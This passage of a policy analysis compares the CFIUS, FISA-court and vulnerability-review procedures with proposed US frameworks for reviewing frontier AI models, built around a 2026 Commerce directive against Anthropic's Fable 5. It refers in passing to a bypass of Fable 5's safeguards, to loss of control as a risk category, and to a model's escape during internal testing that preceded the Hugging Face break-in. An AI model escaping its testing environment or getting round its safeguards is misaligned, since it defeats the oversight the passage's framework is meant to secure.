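2. **Investigation.** If the risk remains, or a foreign government would gain control, the committee usually has another 45 days. It can add 15 days once, in extraordinary circumstances.
3. **Decision.** If the case goes to the president, he has 15 days to announce what he will do.

The limits add up to 120 days, but a case can take longer. The count starts only when the committee accepts the notice, and a company can withdraw its notice with the committee's permission and submit it again. The start of the 30 days in the AI executive order is similarly uncertain.

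The committee can suspend a deal while it investigates, but it must base that decision on an analysis of the threat, the vulnerabilities and the consequences. Members who want a different outcome must justify it in writing. The committee can also let a deal proceed on conditions, which it must review periodically and end or change when the threat no longer requires them. Anthropic's commitments to the Commerce Department in June 2026 came with no published rule of that kind.

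Most of the evidence stays secret. The public cannot get companies' filings under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress receives a notice or report on each completed case, and certain members can ask for a briefing. The statute also bars courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a deal, which for a long time left companies with little recourse.

Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, challenged the system after buying four wind-farm projects in Oregon in March 2012. One site was inside restricted airspace that the Navy used for training, and the others were within seven miles of it. Ralls notified the committee in June, answered its questions and gave a presentation. In July the committee ordered Ralls to stop construction, and in September President Obama ordered it to sell the projects within 90 days. Neither the committee nor the president told Ralls what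 evidence they had relied on.

The government later conceded in court that other foreign-owned turbines were operating near the same airspace. But Ralls could not explain why its own turbines were no more dangerous, because it did not know what worried officials. Anthropic made a similar comparison in June 2026 when it pointed out that other companies' models could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

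The D.C. Circuit ruled for Ralls in July 2014 in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*. Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, described the case as the first in which a federal court considered how due process applies to the committee. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that officials must at least tell an affected company what they are doing, show it the unclassified evidence behind the decision and give it a chance to reply. She dissented in September 2026, when the same court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

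The court did not question the president's view of the danger. It held that the ban on judicial review covers his decision, but not the government's failure to hear the company first. The government argued that a strong national-security interest excused that failure. Henderson answered that this interest justifies only withholding classified information. She also rejected the argument that Ralls had given up its rights by not seeking approval before the purchase, since the rules allowed companies to file afterwards. A developer that skipped a voluntary AI review could likewise argue that it had not given up its rights.

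*Ralls* leaves a large gap because it lets officials rely on classified evidence without showing it to the company. If all the evidence were classified, the company might learn only that officials planned to act. The evidence behind the Commerce directive was probably not all classified, since it included findings from Amazon, a private company. Anthropic would also have had to show that it lost property, which seems feasible. Henderson cited an old Supreme Court ruling that valid contracts are property, and the directive stopped Anthropic from serving its customers.

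The ruling also bears on whether Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the directive, can continue its case now that Lutnick has lifted the controls. The president replaced the committee's order against Ralls after 57 days. Henderson held that a court could still review it, because such orders always expire too soon for a full lawsuit and there was "some likelihood" that Ralls would face another. The Commerce directive lasted 18 days, and Lutnick reserved the right to bring it back. But Henderson's reasoning applies only if such orders are typically short. The law at the time limited committee orders to 90 days, whereas an "is informed" letter has no fixed end, so Legion would have a harder time showing that such letters are typically short-lived.

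The court ruled for Ralls but did not give the company its wind farms back. It sent the case back so that Ralls could see the unclassified evidence and respond, and Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

### A court that hears only the government

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978. The FBI normally has to persuade one of the court's judges that there is probable cause before it can wiretap someone in the United States as a suspected foreign agent. The target isn't told, because a spy who knew about the wiretap would stop using the phone. The judge therefore hears only the government's side.

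In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the court had secretly approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Congress responded with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which requires the court to keep a list of at least five outside advisers eligible for security clearances. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. The act also requires officials to review every opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law and publish as much of it as they can. If national security requires them to withhold the whole opinion, they must publish a summary.

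The public also gets statistics on the use of surveillance powers, in a report ODNI has published every year since 2014, according to its *Reports & Publications 2025* (2025). The latest report, covering 2025, came out on 1 April 2026, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report*.

These reforms made secret law more visible, but they did little to correct mistakes about facts. In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, reported on four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. He found 17 significant errors and omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the judges that Page had been an approved contact of another US government agency, which might have explained some of his dealings with Russians. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to say that Page was "not a source",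 and later pleaded guilty to a crime. Horowitz found no evidence in documents or testimony that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation. The Justice Department conceded that at least two of the four applications lacked a sufficient basis.

Horowitz then examined a sample of 29 other applications. FBI agents are supposed to keep a file of documents supporting each factual statement they make to the court. Four files were missing, and he found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all 25 of the others. The Justice Department later said only a few of the errors were material and none invalidated the court's approval. Even so, the judges had relied on a fact-checking procedure that the FBI often did not follow.

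An outside adviser would probably not have caught the errors about Page. The 2015 law brings in advisers for difficult legal questions, and his case appeared routine. A judge can't easily notice what a persuasive application leaves out, especially if the target is the person most likely to know. In May 2020 the Senate voted 77–19 to use advisers in more cases that involve political campaigns, the press or religious groups, and to make the government hand over evidence that weakens its case. The bill never became law.

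It took an inspector with access to the FBI's files to find the problem, about three years after the first application. No comparable inspection of the government's AI reviews has become public.

### What carries over to AI models

Officials have a much weaker reason to exclude an AI developer from a review than to exclude a surveillance target. A suspect who learns of a wiretap can defeat it, and telling a software company about a zero-day gives up the secret. But an AI developer usually wants to fix a dangerous flaw in its model, and it knows the model better than anyone in the government. In June 2026, officials wanted Anthropic to fix a problem but, by the company's account, gave it no details of the threat. Of the three review processes, CFIUS is the closest parallel because the company takes part and can propose changes to the deal.

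The committee's timetable would be too slow for frontier models, though. The full 120 days is longer than the 90-day review that President Trump abandoned in May 2026, and a model could be outdated before the process ended. The VEP is much faster. According to Zero Day, its original charter gave the secretariat one business day to alert the other agencies, which then had five days to respond. So agencies can consult one another within days, at least on paper, but testing a new model takes longer than discussing a known flaw.

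AI is putting pressure on the faster process too. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit flaws. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that, starting in February 2027, Google's bug-hunting team will publish flaws after 60 days, and starting in January 2028, after 30 days. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the VEP has to change because AI will produce a flood of flaws. The government disclosed 39 in a year, while Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found thousands within months. If agencies start using such models to search for flaws, a board that debates each flaw separately could soon fall behind.

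A decision about an AI model also goes out of date. The Oregon turbines would have been just as close to the Navy's airspace five years later, but a model's danger depends partly on what rival models can do, and its developer can change the safeguards after launch. A restriction that made sense in June may be pointless by September if an open-weight model then has the same capabilities. Under the VEP, officials reconsider each withheld flaw every year, and in 2023 they reversed 10 of their earlier decisions, but a year between reviews would be far too long for AI models.

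Withdrawing a popular model affects many more people than the other decisions. The order against Ralls concerned property worth about $6 million and mainly affected one company. The Commerce directive cut off access for security teams, foreign governments and ordinary subscribers who had no part in the dispute. None of the three processes gives such people a hearing. The VEP comes closest, because officials have to consider everyone who uses the flawed software, but only government agencies vote.

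Widespread use can also be a reason for the government to act before holding a hearing. While a company prepares its answer, people may be using its model to attack hospitals or banks. Courts let the government act first in a real emergency and hold the hearing soon afterwards, so *Ralls* would not prevent a quick shutdown of a hosted model. For an open-weight model, a later hearing would do little for either side, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

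## What a transparent framework would contain

Unlike CFIUS and the other older processes, several proposals from companies and policy groups are designed for AI models. OpenAI published its proposal on 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed the executive order. Anthropic followed on 10 June, the day after it released Fable 5 and two days before the Commerce directive. No proposal covers every part of a procedure, but together they offer at least one option for most parts.

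### Which models and which dangers

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold the EU uses, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The full proposal would have a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, so the rules could change if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computation.

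OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require tests only for the most capable models, but gives no threshold. Khan (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, compares the plan's required tests and audits to a tollbooth for start-ups about to reach the frontier. Whether the expense keeps these start-ups out depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for the tests and audits.

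*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, instead proposes a published scale of hazard levels, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and other agencies would have six months to publish the levels and the safeguards each one requires. Six months may be too short. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

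Congress could combine these approaches. Developers could check published thresholds for computation and spending to see whether they have to submit a model, and tests would then place submitted models on the published hazard scale. Only the test tasks and exact scores would need to stay secret.

The framework also has to list the dangers that justify intervention. Anthropic lists four: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes limiting the government's power to these four. A short list makes it harder for officials to hold back a model because they dislike its political answers.

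Khan objects that OpenAI's similar definition of safety leaves out fraud, privacy and discrimination, which is convenient for companies that sell AI products. Her objection is a good reason to keep other laws on those harms, but not to let officials take a model offline over them. A harder problem is that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. Until there is, officials would do better to base an order about loss of control on an actual incident than on a test score.

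### Who runs the tests

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which need to pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He would let either a government agency or private organisations do the testing, as long as the government authorised and inspected the private ones. Private testers can usually hire faster and pay more than an agency, but they have a reason to be lenient if developers choose them. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in a policy paper that no arrangement of these "private assurers" can replace government authority. Khan adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

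Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI, the civilian testing office, would take on the job once it had enough staff and expertise. It would also develop some of its methods with the companies it tests. This would favour OpenAI, which would be helping to design its own tests. Some cooperation is hard to avoid because developers have the models and much of the expertise, but CAISI could take their advice on methods without showing them the final tasks.

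The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using outside experts from government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. On its reading of the executive order, the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The centres already have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. But they work under contract for the Pentagon, which has been fighting Anthropic in court, so it is not clear that they would be independent of the government.

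Tests also need a deadline. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI did not finish in time. This would stop officials from blocking a model by never finishing the review. It would also favour OpenAI and other large developers, because an understaffed office could not delay their launches. Khan concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release. Congress could allow one short extension if the testers explained in writing what they still had to check.

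### What officials would have to find

Amodei would let the government act against "unacceptable risks", while Anthropic refers to a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Neither phrase tells a developer what test result would lead to an order. Officials could make the standard more precise by answering four questions in writing:

1. Which of the listed dangers could the model contribute to, and how?
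2. How much does it add to what people can already do with other tools?
3. How well do the safeguards on the public version reduce the danger?
4. Why would a milder measure not be enough?

The second question was central to the dispute over Fable 5, because Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same things. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety group FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." Restricting one model does little if customers can get the same help from a competitor's. But if every developer could excuse its model by pointing to the others, officials could never act against any model. Officials should therefore run the same tests on comparable models and, where the results match, apply the same measure to all.

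The third question matters because a dangerous model may be safe to offer with good safeguards. OpenAI wants CAISI to assess the safeguards as well as the model's abilities, so that the assessment covers the product people will use.

### Who decides

In June 2026 there was no obvious office to receive a warning about a model. Axios reports that Amazon's concerns went to Treasury Secretary Bessent, who was already close to the Mythos rollout because major banks planned to use it. A framework should name one office to receive such warnings and one official to decide how to respond. That official should not also run the tests, because people who have publicly committed to a result may find it hard to admit a mistake.

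OpenAI would have CAISI's director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member. This would bring CAISI's findings to someone with influence, but leave a political appointee in charge. The Federation of American Scientists would leave the final decision with security-cleared federal agencies after an outside assessment, much as the government approves cloud services for its own use. An independent commission would be better protected from the White House, but might be slower in an emergency.

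Amodei asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and Anthropic's full proposal mentions procedural, judicial and structural safeguards. A simple safeguard would be to require officials to record every contact with a competitor, investor or customer of the developer under review. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. The people judging Amazon's warning should have to take these ties into account, even though the ties don't make the warning wrong.

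### Notice and milder measures

Before restricting a model, officials should normally give the developer a written notice that describes the danger, the evidence and any fix they would accept. The notice should include enough technical detail for an engineer to reproduce the problem, with classified parts in a separate annex. If officials have to act at once, they can put a short statement of reasons in the order and send the full evidence the next day.

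Microsoft proposes that Congress set out graduated measures in advance. Officials would first ask for information, tests, stronger safeguards, monitoring or conditions on how the company offers a model. If those were not enough, they could restrict access to resources such as computing power or put the technology under stronger public control. For a hosted model, intermediate measures could include blocking some kinds of requests, checking customers' identities or limiting access to trusted partners. Security teams might then be able to keep using a model they need while the developer fixes it.

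Mild measures can also be abused. An official who would hesitate to take a model offline might impose a dozen small conditions that nobody outside the company hears about. Each measure therefore needs its own written reasons and end date.

Microsoft's plan would also suit Microsoft in some ways. Under the plan, cloud and AI providers would check who is buying large amounts of computing power or access to risky capabilities, which is easier for a large company with an established compliance department. Governments would also build on the industry's existing practices, which companies like Microsoft helped to develop. But Microsoft would have to pass the same compulsory tests if it built a model at the frontier.

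Anthropic's proposal includes another way to deter a dangerous release: fines based on the developer's worldwide revenue that would rise with repeated violations. Fines would leave the developer in control of its product, but a company might decide that a profitable launch was worth the fine. They work better for missed reports and broken conditions than for the release of a model that could cause irreversible harm.

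### Time limits and appeals

The Center for American Progress supports only a temporary power to restrict a model. An order should expire on a fixed date unless officials test the model again and make a new finding. It should also end early if the developer makes the repair described in the notice.

Competition with China is one reason to keep restrictions short. In May 2026 the think tank IAPS estimated in *After Mythos* that China's AI industry was roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If that estimate still holds, a restriction meant to keep a capability from China's government may lose most of its purpose within eight months. A shorter restriction could still give defenders time to repair their software.

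The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to be able to override an order, and courts to be able to review one, whatever law officials use to issue it. Those checks would therefore also cover an "is informed" letter.

Classified evidence makes an appeal harder. Under the *Ralls* decision, the government only has to show a company the unclassified evidence. Congress could let security-cleared lawyers and technical experts see the rest on the company's behalf. The judge could read everything and make officials give the company an unclassified summary detailed enough for it to answer the government's case.

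A cleared lawyer still could not ask the developer's engineers about secret details, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. The first problem may be smaller for the leading AI companies than for most others. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance before their dispute, so some of its staff could probably have examined the evidence.

OpenAI's plan avoids much of this difficulty because CAISI could only recommend changes. But if Commerce officials kept their disputed powers under export-control law, a developer could follow every step of the plan and still receive a letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

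### Trusted partners

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function. An electricity company might qualify because it protects critical infrastructure, and a volunteer group because it maintains software that millions of people use. If the criteria were public, a rejected applicant could compare itself with an accepted one, and officials would find it harder to choose partners for political reasons.

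An organisation's function alone should not qualify it for access, because a hospital with weak security could let attackers reach the model. There may also be too many qualified applicants for the available computing power. NIST would need to add minimum security requirements and an order of priority, and officials would need a deadline for answering applications. Attackers might use published criteria to pose as eligible organisations, but officials can check identities without hiding the rules.

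OpenAI wants companies to remain free to share models with independent researchers and other outside testers before or during CAISI's review. If Congress extended this freedom to cover foreign government testers, Britain's AI Security Institute could start testing without waiting for CAISI to finish.

### Open-weight models

The review framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. Congress could instead treat them like other models, or require more evidence before their release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons favors the second option. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps the committee wants to fill.

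Testers would have to examine an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, since users can often remove them. Automatic release after a missed testing deadline would also be riskier for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. A developer could offer the model through its own servers while waiting for the result.

Strict rules for open models would benefit Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models compete with open ones. The Center for American Progress therefore has good reason to want disclosure and court review for restrictions on open-weight models too. Thresholds like Anthropic's would also spare most small open-source developers and leave the stricter rules for the few companies able to train a frontier model.

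### What Congress and the public should see

OpenAI and Anthropic both want developers to publish test results. OpenAI would also require them to explain how they responded to CAISI's findings, and Anthropic would have an independent evaluator publish a review of the developer's own work. Under both proposals, the public would learn more about companies than about the government.

OpenAI's proposal would let companies remove trade secrets and security details from their reports. Khan warns that these categories could cover almost anything, and suggests giving a regulator the full reports and having someone settle disputes over what was removed. The proposal would also require companies to report serious incidents "involving deployed models". That wording would favour OpenAI, because it might exclude a model's escape during internal testing, like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

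Officials should also have to report their own actions. They could tell Congress about an order within a day or two and publish a short notice once the immediate danger had passed. A quarterly report could give the number of models reviewed, how long the reviews took, how many missed their deadline, and how many trusted partners officials accepted and rejected. It should also count informal requests, because officials could otherwise avoid the procedure by telephoning a developer, as they did before the launch of GPT-5.6.

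### Illustration: 12 June under a published procedure

The following example uses invented deadlines and assumes that a procedure like this existed when Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The exact time of Amazon's call to Bessent is not public, so the deadlines run from 6 p.m. on Thursday 11 June.

| Time since the warning | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | Thursday 11 June, 6 p.m. | The responsible office receives Amazon's report and sends it to Anthropic and the testers |
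| 24 hours | Friday 12 June, 6 p.m. | The testers report how far the bypass reaches and whether other models give the same help; Anthropic gets a written preliminary finding |
| 48 hours | Saturday 13 June, 6 p.m. | Anthropic replies and proposes a repair or a temporary limit |
| 72 hours | Sunday 14 June, 6 p.m. | The responsible official chooses the mildest measure that is enough and gives written reasons |
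| 10 days | Sunday 21 June, 6 p.m. | If Anthropic appeals, a judge decides by now whether to suspend the measure |
| 17 days | Sunday 28 June, 6 p.m. | The measure ends unless officials have made a new finding |

Under such a framework, Anthropic would have received the government's reasons and evidence by 6 p.m. on Friday, 39 minutes after it actually received Lutnick's letter. If the testers had confirmed that other models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit, it might have been sensible to block more security questions until Anthropic had trained a better classifier. Most customers could have kept using Fable 5.

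Mythos 5 would have needed a separate finding, because a way around Fable 5's classifiers was a weak reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted organisations. If officials suspected that a China-linked group was using Mythos, they could have given Anthropic the evidence and asked it to suspend that customer.

The procedure would also have recorded what each side offered, which officials and Anthropic still dispute. Anthropic would have had to accept or reject a specific written request by Saturday evening. A refusal without a good reason would have justified a stronger measure on Sunday.

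Fable 5 would have stayed online for up to three days with a known weakness. The risk would have been fairly small if few people knew the technique. If the testers had found that it unlocked a wide range of attacks, or that attackers were already using it, officials could have used an emergency procedure:

- **Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m.:** Anthropic gets an order to withdraw the model, with brief reasons.
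- **Monday 15 June, 5:21 p.m.:** officials must have heard Anthropic's objections.
- **Friday 19 June, 5:21 p.m.:** a judge must have decided whether to suspend the order.
- **Friday 26 June, 5:21 p.m.:** the order ends unless new tests support an extension.

Even this emergency order would have ended four days before Lutnick lifted the actual controls. But the example works only if testers can examine a bypass overnight and a judge with a security clearance is available within days. Without funding for both, officials would miss the deadlines or accept weak evidence to meet them.

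### Illustration: what a 30-day review would cost

A review is a greater burden on developers who replace their models quickly. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every *T* days and each one spends 30 days in review before release. The developer's newest finished model is in review for 30/*T* of the time. The dates of some 2026 releases give a rough idea of *T*.

| Starting point | Next model | Days between | Share spent in a 30-day review |
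|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | 63 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 69 | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 public launch, 9 July | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 56 | 54% |

At that pace, the newest model would be under review about half the time. The review would delay each model's successor too, so the public would still have each model for as long as before, but 30 days later.

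This is a rough estimate from two pairs of models. Release dates do not show when a developer finished a model, Mythos Preview never had a general release, and the government delayed GPT-5.6. With 150 days between models, the share would fall to 20%. The review would also add less delay if it overlapped with the developer's own tests. If those tests would have taken 20 of the 30 days anyway, the review would add only 10 days, or 18% of a 56-day interval.

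If trusted partners then had the model for 13 days, as with GPT-5.6, the total wait would be 43 days, or 77% of the shortest interval. The 90-day review in the May draft of the executive order would have been longer than any of the three intervals, so a developer could have finished its next model before officials finished reviewing the previous one.

### Where the proposals agree and conflict

The three companies agree that testing should be compulsory for the most capable models, which goes further than the executive order. They disagree about what the government should be able to do with the results.

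| Proposal | Testing | Who tests | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory | An agency or authorised private evaluators | Yes, for four kinds of catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI | Compulsory once CAISI is ready | CAISI before release; certified private assessors at intervals | No |
| Microsoft | Compulsory at the frontier | Government, alongside companies and outside evaluators | Graduated measures set in law |
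| Center for American Progress | Clear requirements, not specified | Not specified | Temporary, with court review |
| Federation of American Scientists | Voluntary, under the executive order | Government-funded research centres | None added |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Continuous | Federal examiners inside companies | Not specified |

OpenAI's position may be changing. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published after the Hugging Face break-in, supports government interventions to help pace AI development but leaves the details for later. Members of Congress have moved closer to Anthropic's position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals, including a revised FRONTIER Act, that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval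 before every release of an advanced model.

A voluntary testing programme cannot examine a company that does not take part, though supporters can argue that it is quicker to set up and easier to change. Britain's AI Security Institute takes the voluntary approach in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), offering developers its expertise without seeking to impose requirements. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for compulsory audits and for safety standards set by the government rather than the companies.

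The proposals also differ on state law. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state rules on the same risks. This would favour OpenAI and other national companies because they would have only one set of rules to follow. Khan warns that if Congress cancelled state laws before CAISI had working tests, neither system would protect the public. Anthropic would keep the state laws unless the federal replacement was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. The three bills in Congress would all leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some of them.

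The framework would also have to specify whether a civilian or an intelligence agency leads. The NSA knows how attackers work and can use classified information in its tests. But it also benefits from hacking tools, and its secrecy makes it a poor choice to run a public procedure. OpenAI proposes that CAISI lead while security agencies provide staff, data and secure computers. This division of work is sensible, though Khan doubts that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements exist in usable form.

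The last disagreement is about when to test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft would test models before release, while Helen Toner would have assessors examine each company's most capable models about once a quarter. Britain's AI Security Institute finds that risks are now appearing earlier, during development, which supports part of her argument. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, also wants continuous independent testing, as Stiffler (2026) reports in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*.

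But a quarter lasts about 91 days, longer than any interval between models in the example above, so a company could release a model and replace it between two visits. Federal examiners who worked inside each company would avoid this problem. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* compares them to the officials who oversee large banks and nuclear plants. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could probably find enough examiners, but it would have to rotate them to keep them from growing too close to the companies. If the examiners had already studied a model during training, the check before release could be much shorter than 30 days.
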